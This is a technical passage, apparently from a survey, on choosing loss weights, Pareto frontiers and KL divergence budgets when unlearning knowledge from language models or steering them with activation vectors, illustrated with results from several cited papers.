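| Retain loss only | 38.20 | 19.4 | 48.6 | 44.96 | 18.9 | 60.3 |
| 4 | 35.60 | 11.5 | 1.8 | 42.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 34.93 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 44.75 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.67 | 36.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.68 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 35.30 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 44.64 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

It holds for the 3B model at every weight, but for the 1B model only at weights of 1.5 and below. At a weight of 4, more than a tenth of the harmful questions still succeed.

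Changing the retain weight affected how much OLMo-2-7B retained but hardly affected how much it forgot. Its jailbreak success rate never exceeded 0.3%, but as the weight fell from 4 to 0.053, medical accuracy fell from 48.0% to 44.8% and the score for summarising medical questions fell from 0.298 to 0.240. When the models had to retain mathematics instead, the weight hardly affected forgetting in any of the four, and success rates never exceeded 1% on any of the harmful or jailbreak sets.

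Two details in the published tables are reasons for caution. For OLMo-2-1B with medicine, the retain weights 4 and 1.5 have identical scores on five of six measures, and the sixth differs by 0.1 points. The weights 0.67 and 0.25 also have nearly identical retention scores. Separately trained models rarely agree so closely, so some of these rows may come from the same checkpoint. The original Llama-3.2-3B also has a medical accuracy of 42.90% in one table and 47.65% in another. Compared with the first figure, unlearning did not lower the model's medical accuracy, but compared with the second, it lowered it by 3 to 5 points at every weight.

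In *Cascade*, Yu and colleagues multiply the retain loss by a coefficient α, which they say controls the trade-off between forgetting and utility. Their default is 0.58, with a learning rate of 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ and seven epochs. One of their three forget losses has no lower bound, so the trade-off at α = 0.58 also depends on the learning rate and number of epochs.

Their ablations on Llama-3.2-3B give indirect evidence of the trade-off. Removing part of the forget side raises the relative weight of the retain loss if α stays the same. In all four variants they tested, utility rose from 0.615 to between 0.629 and 0.659. Forgetting weakened, as overlap with the forgotten answers rose from 0.018 to between 0.055 and 0.830. Each removed component also has its own effect, so the change in relative weight explains only part of these results.

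Batorski and Swoboda ran an extensive grid search over the hyperparameters of SimNPO on the 10% version of TOFU. Tuning shifted the trade-off between forgetting and utility, but even the best run scored well below the loss that their own search had found. They conclude that the form of the loss matters more than its coefficients. Their search could also adjust the coefficients and number of epochs for each candidate, so it could vary everything the SimNPO grid did as well as the form of the loss.

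### Why one sweep is flat and another steep

The steering sweep and the flat unlearning sweeps differ partly because of where their grids end. The highest retain weight that Sasaki and colleagues tried is 4. At that weight, the jailbreak success rate on Llama-3.2-3B is zero, but without the forget loss it is 60.3%, so forgetting must break down somewhere above 4. On Llama-3.2-1B, the breakdown has already begun at 4.

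The scoring also hides differences between low weights. In Sasaki and colleagues' evaluation, a prompt gets a fixed refusal whenever the model's output distribution is close enough to uniform. Once the weight is low enough for every harmful prompt to meet that threshold, the success rate is zero, and lowering the weight further cannot improve it.

The number of trained parameters probably also affects how wide a range of λ works. A model with billions of adjustable weights can learn to treat medical and harmful prompts differently, so it can satisfy both losses over a wide range of λ, whereas a steering vector has to use the same direction for both kinds of prompt.

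Wollschläger and colleagues also rescale their direction to length 1 after every step, so a higher penalty cannot shorten it, unlike in the one-number model. The penalty can only turn the direction towards one that has less influence on the output, which could make efficacy drop suddenly. Suppose training can end at either an effective direction, with a target loss of 1.0 and a KL of 0.4 nats, or one that does almost nothing, with a target loss of 3.0 and a KL of zero. Their weighted sums are 1.0 + 0.4λ and 3.0, so the effective direction has the lower sum only when λ is below 5. Efficacy would then hold steady up to 5 and vanish just above it. Nobody has shown that this happened in Qwen2.5-3B, but it would fit the pattern.

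### Reading the results

When the scores hardly change with λ, the trainer should first look at the two losses. If the losses change and the scores do not, the scores may be too coarse. When Yu and colleagues questioned unlearned models in several different ways, none of the replies with NPO contained the exact forgotten answer, yet their average overlap with those answers was still 0.268. A sweep scored by exact matches could therefore show zero at many weights while the amount of leaked information varied. If the losses hardly change either, the trainer should continue a few runs for twice as many steps to check whether they stopped too early. If a region stays flat after both checks, the choice of λ within it matters little.

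A sudden drop in the effect can come from a real trade-off or from unstable training. The trainer can usually tell which from the training curves. If the losses oscillate or explode, a lower learning rate may remove the drop. If they are smooth, the trainer can test more values of λ around the drop and start one run at a λ just above the drop from the solution found just below it. If that run keeps the effect while a run from a fresh start loses it, training can converge to at least two different solutions, and the outcome depends on the starting point as well as on λ.

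If the best result is at the edge of the grid, the grid is too narrow. For OLMo-2-1B with medicine, Sasaki and colleagues chose a retain weight of 0.053, the lowest they tried. It was the only setting that reduced the success rate of every harmful and jailbreak set to 1% or less. An even lower weight might do as well or better, but finding where retention begins to suffer would require another run.

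Noise can also look like an effect of λ. With mathematics as the skill to retain, Llama-3.2-3B scored 63.5%, 62.9%, 60.4% and 62.9% on GSM8K at retain weights of 4, 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25. The test has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of problems alone, and the dip at 0.67 may well be chance. Small test sets also make a score of zero less conclusive, since no successes on 100 harmful questions is still compatible with a true rate of 3%.

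Scores also vary between seeds. If scores at the same λ have a standard deviation of *s* and the trainer runs *n* seeds per setting, the difference between two settings' averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With *s* = 2 points and three seeds, that is 1.6 points, and with so few runs a difference of less than about 4.5 points could easily be chance. The top score in a sweep also tends to be too high. If nine weights were equally good and she ran each only once, the best would on average look 3 points better than it is, so she should rerun the weight she picks with new seeds before reporting its score.

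## Drawing the frontier and choosing a point on it

Each run in a sweep has an efficacy score and a retention score. The trainer can plot the runs on these two axes and remove any run that another beats on one score and at least matches on the other. The remaining runs form the Pareto frontier. She then has to pick one of them to use or report, and common rules for picking it can lead to very different models.

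### From a list of runs to a frontier

One run dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. You can find the frontier, the set of runs that no other run dominates, by sorting the runs from best retention to worst and keeping a run only if its efficacy beats that of every run above it.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) reports enough results to try this. They used nine methods to make GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, forget some of TOFU's fictitious authors. They measured efficacy by leakage, the share of probing prompts to which the model's reply is close in meaning to the forgotten answer. They measured retention by perplexity on retained answers, the exponential of the cross-entropy per token. Lower is better for both.

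| Method | Leakage (%) | Retain perplexity | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.88 | 1.24 | yes |
| SELU | 92.88 | 1.29 | yes |
| AltPO | 97.50 | 1.58 | no, SELU dominates it |
| Seed-Only | 93.25 | 2.61 | no, SELU dominates it |
| GRAPHSU | 46.83 | 3.27 | yes |
| NPO-TR | 91.50 | 4.79 | no, GRAPHSU dominates it |
| GA | 97.13 | 24.91 | no, GRAPHSU dominates it |
| GA+KL | 97.13 | 24.91 | no, GRAPHSU dominates it |
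| GRU | 38.13 | 79.11 | yes |

GRAPHSU is the paper's method. It extends forgetting to training examples related to the forget set, and Seed-Only is the same method without this extension. GA is gradient ascent, and GA+KL adds a KL penalty. GA and GA+KL have identical scores, which suggests either that the penalty's weight was too low to affect the results or that both rows come from the same run.

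The plot should also show the unmodified model, which had 91.25% leakage and a retain perplexity of 4.30 in a separate experiment by Khan and colleagues. DPO and SELU both leaked slightly more than that, so the models at the low-perplexity end of this frontier have forgotten nothing. Their perplexity is much lower than the unmodified model's, probably because they trained on retained answers.

Marking the original model on the plot reveals the same effect in another study. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) reports that two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, scored higher than the original model on TOFU's utility measure. Both methods train on retained answers that also appear in the utility test.

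A model retrained without the forget data shows how much forgetting is enough. When Shkabrii and colleagues removed 1% of TOFU's authors, the retrained model's answers still contained 41% of the words in the forgotten answers. Some of this overlap came from facts that are easy to guess, such as an author's gender or birthplace, and some from words that appear in almost any answer. A run that scores far below 41% has therefore gone past the goal, possibly by breaking the model's replies. At a high forgetting strength, their own method, PINT, mostly gave empty answers to questions about the forgotten authors. For hazardous knowledge, where no retrained model exists, they marked the random-guessing score instead, which is 25% on four-option questions.

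The choice of efficacy measure can change the frontier substantially. Shkabrii and colleagues scored the same runs on MUSE's news articles in two ways. When they asked questions about the articles, no method forgot as much as the retrained model while keeping more than two thirds of the original model's utility. When they tested whether the model could reproduce the text word for word, PINT matched the retrained model while keeping 91% of the utility. A developer with a copyright complaint might reasonably use the word-for-word test, but one who has to remove private facts needs to test with questions.

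### The protocol of Forget What Comes Next

Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with six other methods in eight settings and drew a frontier for each method. They started from each method's published configuration and widened the ranges of the learning rate and loss constants until the runs ranged from a nearly unchanged model to one that reached the target level of forgetting. Where a small change in a constant sharply changed the results, they added values in between. The search covered about 2,400 configurations and took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs. Within each benchmark, all methods used the same model, data, optimiser, batch size and training length.

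This is a much better basis for comparison than one run per method, since the rule for picking that run can change which method looks best. However, all runs on a benchmark shared one random seed, and some methods have more constants to tune than others. Gradient ascent has only a learning rate, while SimNPO has up to four more constants. Keeping only the best runs biases results upward, and this bias grows with the number of runs. Every method got the same budget of nine runs on only one benchmark, which tests whether a model has forgotten random noise added to its training data.

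The trainer can plot every run as a faint point, with each setting's average on top, to show how much results vary between seeds. She should build the frontier from the averages, because a frontier of single runs favors those that did well by chance.

Results can vary more between seeds on one axis than on the other. With three seeds on Llama-3-70B, PINT cut accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions to 27.6% ± 0.9, while MMLU accuracy was 75.0% ± 0.2. A second setting with 28.0% and 75.0% would be dominated, but the 0.4-point difference is well within the variation between seeds, so the trainer should keep that setting. Error bars alone don't show whether the runs that forget more also retain less, which is another reason to plot the individual runs.

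### Settings that no weight can reach

A sweep over λ can miss good settings however fine the grid is. Suppose training could produce three models, and none of them dominates another:

| Setting | Target loss | Retain loss | Sum at λ = 0.5 | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The weighted sum is λ for A, 0.6 + 0.6λ for B and 1 for C. B beats A only if λ > 1.5, and it beats C only if λ < 0.67. No weight satisfies both conditions, so B never has the lowest sum. With a limit of 0.6 on the retain loss, the trainer finds B, because A exceeds the limit and C has a higher target loss.

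On a plot of the two losses, B lies above the straight line from A to C, so it is on a non-convex part of the frontier. Weighted sums cannot find points there, a problem that *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines. They can recover the whole frontier if the set of attainable results, together with everything worse than them, is convex. If a continuous frontier bulges away from the origin, it still has points with slope −λ on the bulge, but each has the highest weighted sum among nearby points on the frontier, so gradient descent moves away from it.

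A limit can reach every point on the frontier. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates the standard theorem that every frontier point minimises one loss under a limit on the other, if the limit equals the point's value for that other loss. Ties complicate the choice. If a fourth setting had a target loss of 0.6 and a retain loss of 0.5, it would dominate B, but both would be optimal under the retain-loss limit of 0.6. The trainer should then take the one with the lower retain loss.

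Frontiers can bulge in this way when training has two kinds of solution. Each kind may have its own convex curve, but where the curves cross, the combined frontier has a corner that points away from the origin. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) describes this for the design of mechanical structures. Two competing directions for a steering vector could produce the same kind of corner. They are also a possible cause of the sharp drop in Wollschläger and colleagues' sweep.

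Nobody has established how often this happens in steering or unlearning. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares a weighted sum with a method that doesn't require convexity, for reducing bias in models trained on census data. The two methods produced similar frontiers, although the weighted sum needed more runs to cover its own.

The missed points are not always worth having either. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-2 Medium forget everything about an author, including aliases, three methods were on the frontier: AltPO (97.19% leakage, perplexity 1.30), Seed-Only (96.25%, 4.40) and GRAPHSU (54.60%, 4.94). If the loss is leakage in percentage points plus *w* times perplexity, Seed-Only beats AltPO only for *w* below 0.30 and GRAPHSU only for *w* above 77, so no weight selects it. It is a poor choice anyway, since it leaks almost as much as AltPO and has more than three times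 the perplexity. The case against B is weaker, and for many applications B is the only acceptable choice of the three. Serving A to half of the users and C to the other half would give average losses of 0.5 and 0.5, which is better than B on both counts, but half of the users would then get a model with no protection on the retain set.

A gap in the plot can also appear simply because the grid of weights is too coarse. In the one-number model with *g* = 2 and *F* = 4, the weights 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 give KL divergences of 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 nats. The last three points lie close together, far from the first. The trainer can find out which kind of gap she has by adding weights between the two that border it. If the new runs fall inside the gap, the grid was too coarse. If they all land near one edge or the other, the frontier is probably non-convex there, and she needs a limit on the retain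 loss to reach points inside the gap.

### Best efficacy under a retention cap

The most direct rule for choosing a point is to set the worst acceptable retention and take the most effective run that meets it. Khan and colleagues did this with a retain perplexity of at most 10, and GRAPHSU won. Other caps on the same frontier give other winners:

| Cap on retain perplexity | Winner | Leakage (%) |
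|---|---|---|
| 1.24 to just under 1.29 | DPO | 99.88 |
| 1.29 to just under 3.27 | SELU | 92.88 |
| 3.27 to just under 79.11 | GRAPHSU | 46.83 |
| 79.11 or higher, or no cap | GRU | 38.13 |

GRU leaks 8.7 percentage points less than GRAPHSU, so it would be the best method without a perplexity cap. But its perplexity is more than 18 times that of the unmodified model, which makes it hardly usable. Khan and colleagues call their cap a practical guardrail and also publish the unfiltered frontier. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value, since GRAPHSU is the best method under any cap from 3.27 to 79. Caps below 3.27 make little sense as a test for damage from unlearning, because the original model's perplexity is already 4.30.

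The same cap can have a very different effect on another model. A perplexity of 10 allows GPT-2 Medium's cross-entropy to rise by 0.84 nats per token over the unmodified model. When Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, every method ended with a perplexity below 2, so the cap excluded nothing. A cap of 1.5 would have excluded GRAPHSU, which reached 13.33% leakage at a perplexity of 1.96. AltPO would then have won, with 90.00% leakage at 1.08. Stating the cap as an allowed increase over the original model makes it easier to apply to other models.

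A model can also meet a cap despite damage that the cap's retention measure misses. In one variant of GRAPHSU, Khan and colleagues used a small local model to extract the facts that link related training examples. This variant just met the cap, with a perplexity of 9.95. But on retained examples close to the forget set, the perplexity was 11.54, and the F1 score on retained answers, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, had fallen from 72.55% to 30.27%.

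### The point of sharpest bend

Many frontiers have a bend, or knee, beyond which a further gain in efficacy requires a much larger loss on the other axis. A common way to locate it is to rescale both axes so that the ends of the frontier lie at 0 and 1, draw a straight line between the ends, and take the point farthest from that line on the side of better results. This method selects GRAPHSU on Khan and colleagues' GPT-2 frontier.

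The rule needs no cap, but the result depends on where the frontier ends. Without GRU in the comparison, GRAPHSU would have been an end point, and the bend would have been at SELU, a model that has forgotten nothing.

For a steering vector with small steps, the bend can come entirely from the sweep's range. In the one-number model, the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so on rescaled axes the point farthest from the line is always at a quarter of the sweep's highest KL. For the same vector and model, a sweep from 0 to 0.4 nats puts the bend at 0.1, and a sweep from 0 to 2 nats puts it at 0.5. A bend is more convincing if it stays in place when the trainer extends the sweep.

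### Averages and distances

A trainer can also combine both measures into one score and choose the run with the best score. The harmonic mean of an efficacy score *e* and a retention score *r*, both between 0 and 1, is

$$H = \frac{2er}{e + r}.$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low, so forgetting everything cannot make up for a broken model. To apply it to the GPT-2 frontier, let *e* be one minus the leakage and *r* be the original model's perplexity divided by the run's, capped at 1. GRAPHSU then scores 0.69, SELU 0.13 and GRU 0.10. An ordinary average would give SELU 0.54, even though SELU has forgotten nothing. The unmodified model's harmonic mean is 0.16, higher than SELU's or GRU's, so this baseline is worth computing.

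The harmonic mean treats the two scores as equally important, although their scales may have little in common. A developer who must remove private data may care far more about the last few points of leakage than about a small loss of fluency. The harmonic mean also hides where the damage is. TOFU's utility measure, for example, is a harmonic mean of nine scores covering retained authors, real authors and world facts. If eight of them are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the result is 0.45, the same as if all nine were 0.45. The trainer might be able to fix the first model's one severe fault with better retain data, whereas the second model is mediocre at everything.

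Another option is to measure each point's distance from an ideal point with perfect retention and no trace of the forgotten data. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to compare ways of selecting forget and retain examples. It greys out dominated methods and ranks the rest by Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the axes to account for how much the compared methods' scores vary and correlate.

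This rescaling can produce odd rankings. One of the paper's experiments used gradient ascent with a retain term to make Pythia-2.8B forget facts about a virtual world. With randomly selected examples, the overlap with reference answers was 0.440 on the forgotten material and 0.506 on the rest. With RASLIK, the paper's own selection method, it was 0.098 and 0.476. Most people would choose RASLIK, which forgot far more and retained almost as much. But random selection was closer to the ideal by Mahalanobis distance (54.3 versus 55.5). The forgetting scores varied more than ten times as widely as the retention scores, so a difference of 0.03 in retention outweighed a difference of 0.34 in forgetting. Ordinary straight-line distance reverses the order (0.66 for random selection and 0.53 for RASLIK). Because the rescaling depends on all the methods in the comparison, adding a poor one can also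 change how the others rank.

### Areas for comparing whole frontiers

An area summarises a frontier in one number, so it is useful for comparing methods but not for choosing a point. The usual choice is the hypervolume, which is the size of the region that the frontier dominates, out to a fixed reference point. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) notes that the hypervolume has the attractive property of Pareto compliance, which means that if one frontier dominates another, the dominating frontier also has the larger hypervolume.

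When two frontiers cross, which one has the larger hypervolume can depend on the reference point and the perplexity scale, neither of which is a property of the models. For a single run, the hypervolume is the area of the rectangle between the run and the reference point. With the reference at 100% leakage and a perplexity of 100, GRAPHSU's rectangle is about four times as large as GRU's. GRU's becomes larger when the reference perplexity is above about 543. On a log-perplexity scale, that happens only above 20 billion.

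Shkabrii and colleagues avoid an arbitrary reference point by rescaling forgetting so that the original model is at 0 and the target is at 1. They express utility as a fraction of the original model's utility and cap both values at 1. The area under the frontier is then the average utility over all levels of forgetting. PINT's area averages 0.95 across the benchmarks, and no other method averages more than 0.90.

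The most useful number is often the utility at the target, because an average over all levels includes many that nobody would use. Suppose one method keeps full utility up to 90% of the target and then breaks the model, while another keeps 85% of the utility all the way to the target. The first has the larger area, 0.90 against 0.85, but only the second leaves a usable model at the target. On the random-noise benchmark, PINT retained 91% of the original's utility at the target, and the best alternative retained 63%.

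Rescaling can also inflate a difference. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, clip all frontiers to the plotted range and rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1. Their method, KARU, improves the area by 78.7% over an earlier method, RULE, but in the main results with the same training algorithm, it is better by only 6.6 points on forgetting and 6.3 on retention, on scales from 0 to 100. Their curves also connect checkpoints saved during training, so they trace a run's progress rather than the best trade-off at each level of forgetting.

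### Why the choice needs validation data

Whichever rule the trainer uses, she should apply it to validation data and measure the chosen run on separate test data, because a run that is optimal on one set of examples may not be optimal on another. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* notes this limit of its own frontier method, which finds exactly optimal solutions on the training data but cannot guarantee that they are optimal on the validation or test data.

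A cap makes the problem worse, because the runs that narrowly miss it tend to be the most effective ones. Suppose 20 runs each have a true retention score that misses the cap by one standard error of the measurement. Each has a 16% chance of meeting the cap by luck, and if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 97%. The rule will then probably choose one of these runs over a less effective run that truly meets the cap. On fresh data of the same size, the chosen run has an 84% chance of missing the cap. Setting the validation cap one or two standard errors stricter than the real one makes choosing such a run much less likely.

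For steering and for the retain side of unlearning, a trainer can divide the prompts into three groups, for training, validation and testing. The forget side is harder because the model has to forget every fact in the forget set, so she can't hold out any facts. She can instead hold out some phrasings of the questions about them. In one of their benchmarks, Shkabrii and colleagues trained on four phrasings of each question and tested on two others. With a few more phrasings, she could use some of the held-out ones for validation and keep the rest for testing.

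If the chosen run exceeds the cap on the test data, the trainer should report that. Using the test results to choose another run would turn the test set into a second validation set, and she would need new data to evaluate the new run.

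## Stating a divergence budget and meeting it by stopping or rescaling

A retention cap picks one run out of a finished sweep. A trainer can also write the cap into the problem before she trains anything:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{target}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

As long as a model stays under the divergence budget ε, only the target loss matters. A weighted sum, by contrast, penalizes retain loss however small it is. A run doesn't have to use the whole budget. If the target loss reaches its minimum at a KL divergence of 0.03 nats, a limit of 0.1 nats has no effect.

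With a divergence budget, the trainer decides how much change to accept, on which prompts, over how many tokens, and in which direction to measure the KL divergence, instead of guessing how to weight two losses against each other. Someone who knows the application can make these choices without seeing the target loss, whereas choosing λ requires seeing it.

A KL budget also limits how much probabilities can change, which a penalty weight such as λ = 2 does not. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most √(KL/2). For any set of next tokens, that limit is about 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats and about 7 at 0.01 nats.

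### Choosing the limit

With cross-entropy as the retain loss, the trainer can allow a percentage above the original model's value. Entesari and colleagues, in the unlearning paper, set

$$\varepsilon = (1 + \alpha)\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the original weights. The original model then satisfies the limit with room to spare, so the problem always has a solution. A percentage also stays the same when the loss changes from nats to bits.

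The same percentage is stricter when the starting loss is lower. If the original model has a cross-entropy of 2.5 nats per token on ordinary web text, α = 0.1 allows a rise of 0.25 nats, which raises perplexity by 28%. If the developer has already fine-tuned the model on the retain set and the loss is 0.05 nats, the same α allows a rise of 0.005 nats, which raises perplexity by 0.5%. The rule is useless for KL because the original model's KL from itself is zero, so the rule allows no increase whatever the value of α.

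A trainer can instead base the KL budget on changes that people already accept. For example, many developers quantise their models, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. She can measure the KL between the original model and its quantised version, using the same prompts, argument order and averaging as for the budget. If it is 0.01 nats, and nobody has complained about the quantised model, 0.01 is a reasonable cautious limit. For unlearning, she can fine-tune the starting model twice with different random seeds and measure the KL between the two versions. Changing only the seed for sampling text doesn't help, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

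The comparison is imperfect because the same KL may do more harm when it comes from steering than from quantisation. Quantisation probably scatters small errors in many directions, whereas a steering vector pushes every reply the same way.

If the trainer cares about a particular skill, she can calibrate KL against a benchmark for it. In an example with invented numbers, she accepts a drop of at most 1 point on a benchmark with 14,000 questions. She takes three steering vectors similar to the one she plans to train, adjusts the strength of each to reach five values of KL on the retain prompts, and records the drop in benchmark score at each value.

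| KL (nats per token) | Vector A | Vector B | Vector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.40 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The fall reaches 1 point at about 0.14 nats when averaged over the three vectors, but at 0.10 for vector B, which her new vector may resemble. Each measured fall also has a standard error of about 0.25 points if 9% of the answers change between right and wrong. B's fall at 0.05 nats is 0.5 points, and adding two standard errors brings it to 1.0, so she sets ε = 0.05.

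She should then check the limit on a fourth vector that she didn't use in the calibration, and repeat the whole process for a new model or a very different kind of intervention. Wu and colleagues warn that KL on general text is only a proxy for capability, and this applies here too. A vector that disrupts arithmetic and little else could pass a KL limit calibrated on vectors that do mild damage everywhere.

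### What an average leaves out

A divergence budget normally limits an average over the retain prompts, so a vector can meet it while almost completely changing the model's answer on a few of them. Suppose a trainer measures the next-token KL on 100 prompts and finds 0.01 nats on 98 of them and 4.51 nats on the other two. The average is 0.1 nats. If the original model was certain of its next token, a KL of 0.1 nats means the steered model still gives that token a probability of about 90%, while a KL of 4.51 nats means a probability of about 1%.

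Averages can also hide failures of the intended effect. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and measured the change in its preference for the better answer on 128 test items. The preference moved 4.23 toward the better answer on average, but 1.50 away from it on the seventh-worst item.

Cross-entropy is worse in this respect, because changes on different prompts can offset one another. A model that gets better at half the retain set and worse at the other half may have the same average cross-entropy as before. KL is never negative, so averaging can dilute a large shift on one prompt but not cancel it.

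A limit on cross-entropy may also fail to protect the skill the trainer wants to preserve. When Entesari and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget news articles under such a limit, the overlap between its answers about retained articles and the correct answers fell from 0.555 to 0.397. Their method can't guarantee that a run ends within the limit, so this run may have exceeded it. Cross-entropy on the retained text may also poorly predict how well the model answers questions about it.

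The number of tokens matters because small shifts add up over a reply. At 0.1 nats per token, a 16-token reply has a total of 1.6 nats and a 500-token reply has 50. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit for the longer reply, so its content could be almost entirely different from what the original model would write. In their steering paper, Entesari and colleagues define each token's share of the total as an average over text that the steered model generates. A trainer who measures KL only on the original model's replies will miss how the models differ after the steered model generates text that the original would rarely write.

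The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines which changes it penalizes most. Suppose steering raises the probability of a dangerous token from one in a million to 5% and takes that probability from a token that was almost certain. With the original distribution first, the KL is 0.051 nats, which is within a budget of 0.1. With the steered distribution first, it is 0.49. For a token that falls from 5% to one in a million, the two values swap. A trainer worried about new bad behaviour should therefore put the steered distribution first, and one worried about losing rare but valuable behaviour should put the original first. A trainer can also limit both divergences.

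A limit on a high percentile catches some failures that the average misses, if the percentile is high enough. In the example with 100 prompts, the 95th percentile is 0.01, while the 99th is 4.51. The trainer also needs enough prompts to find rare failures. If 1% of prompts go badly wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 500 has less than a 1% chance.

When a practitioner already knows where damage would matter, separate limits for domains such as Korean, code or medicine are more reliable than one limit on the overall average. If 5% of the retain prompts are in Korean, a KL of 1 nat on every Korean prompt adds only 0.05 nats to that average, so a single limit could miss it. Such damage is quite plausible, since Yang and colleagues found larger losses of relevance and fluency outside English.

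As with a retention cap, she should check whichever limits she chooses on held-out prompts.

### Stopping at the limit

The simplest way to meet a budget is to measure the retain loss during training and stop before it passes ε. In the one-number model with *g* = 2 and *F* = 4, training without a penalty at a learning rate of 0.01 lengthens the vector by 0.02 per step. The KL is 0.097 nats after 11 steps and 0.115 after 12, so a trainer with a budget of 0.1 keeps the vector from step 11, which has a gain of 0.44. The correct λ would have given 0.45, but finding it would have required a sweep.

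Gradient ascent can damage a model within a few steps, so a researcher needs to check divergence often. She needs to measure it on a fixed set of prompts, because the loss on a single training batch is too noisy to act on. If her objective includes a KL penalty, the point where divergence first exceeds the budget is a bad place to stop. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start of training, so the retain loss may overshoot and then come back down. She can let the run continue, save checkpoints, and keep the one with the best target score among those within the budget.

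Stopping at a fixed level of damage is also useful for comparing methods. One developer of unlearning techniques has found it most useful to leave out the retain loss, unlearn until disruption reaches a small threshold, and compare how much each technique has unlearned. This removes the retain weight from the comparison, but it may undervalue a technique that works well only with a retain loss.

### Searching for the largest strength

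A steering vector has a strength that the trainer can change after training. For small steps, the KL grows with the square of the strength, so a vector whose KL is too high needs its strength multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon / \text{KL}}.$$

If the KL is 0.4 nats and the budget is 0.1, the factor is one half. She should then measure the KL again and correct the strength if the quadratic rule was off. The same approach works for unlearning if she multiplies the difference between the new and old weights by a factor between 0 and 1, although the retain loss may not rise smoothly as the factor increases.

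Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, run such a search for every task. Their system steers a language model that acts in simulated environments, such as a household or an online shop. It retrieves similar past tasks, builds a vector from the contrast between good and bad behaviour in them, and tries a fixed list of strengths. It then uses the largest strength α in the list 𝒜 that keeps the KL of the next token within the budget:

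$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha \in \mathcal{A} : \text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\alpha) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Because the search uses the current prompt, an easy prompt can't offset a hard one. The limit still covers only a next-token distribution, while the vector affects everything the model generates afterwards. The search takes 130 ms, more than the 71 ms the model needs to process the prompt. Including retrieval and vector construction, the total is 293 ms, nearly the same as when the system puts written instructions in the prompt instead.

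The strengths on the list should be fairly closely spaced. If the budget allows strengths up to 1.45 and the list contains 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the search picks 1.0 and uses just under half of the budget. Taking the maximum can also go wrong if the KL rises above the limit and then falls below it again at a higher strength. This can't happen for a vector added just before the output layer, but it might for earlier layers. Starting from the lowest strength and stopping at the first one that exceeds the limit is safer.

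Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as a simplified version of one from *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024), but the two rules respond to a large KL in opposite ways. At every token, Scalena and colleagues compute the KL between the unsteered prediction and a strongly steered one, and use that value, capped at 2, as the steering strength. They steer harder when the vector would change the prediction a lot, reasoning that a small KL means the text is already going the right way. A divergence budget would instead call for a lower strength when the KL is large.

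Their experiments show why one strength doesn't suit every vector. On Mistral-7B, replies steered towards another language stayed fairly fluent at high strengths if the steering faded during the reply. Steering towards formal or informal style raised perplexity even at low strengths. In one example, a constant strength of 1 produced a sensible answer in Italian, but a strength of 4 produced Italian words in a meaningless order. A search under a KL budget adapts to such differences without a separate sweep for each property.

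### A closed-form bound on strength

The search requires running the model at several strengths. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, compute a strength directly. They steer reasoning models towards shorter chains of thought with a budget of 0.001 nats, taking the original distribution as the first argument of the KL divergence.

Their derivation begins with the logits. Let *a* be the length of the change in the logits per unit of strength γ, as measured at the unsteered activation. This rate can itself change along the way. If *L* limits how fast it changes, the total shift in the logits is at most γ*a* + ½*L*γ². The KL is at most a quarter of the squared length of the shift, so

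$$\text{KL} \le \tfrac14\left(\gamma a + \tfrac12 L\gamma^2\right)^2.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for γ gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\sqrt{a^2 + 4L\sqrt{\varepsilon}} - a}{L},$$

which approaches 2√ε/*a* as *L* goes to zero. Azizi and colleagues multiply out the square, drop its last term, solve the resulting cubic equation and shrink the answer by a safety factor. The result is slightly more cautious. With *a* = 0.2, *L* = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, their strength is 0.284, the exact solution of the bound is 0.295, and the formula without curvature gives 0.316.

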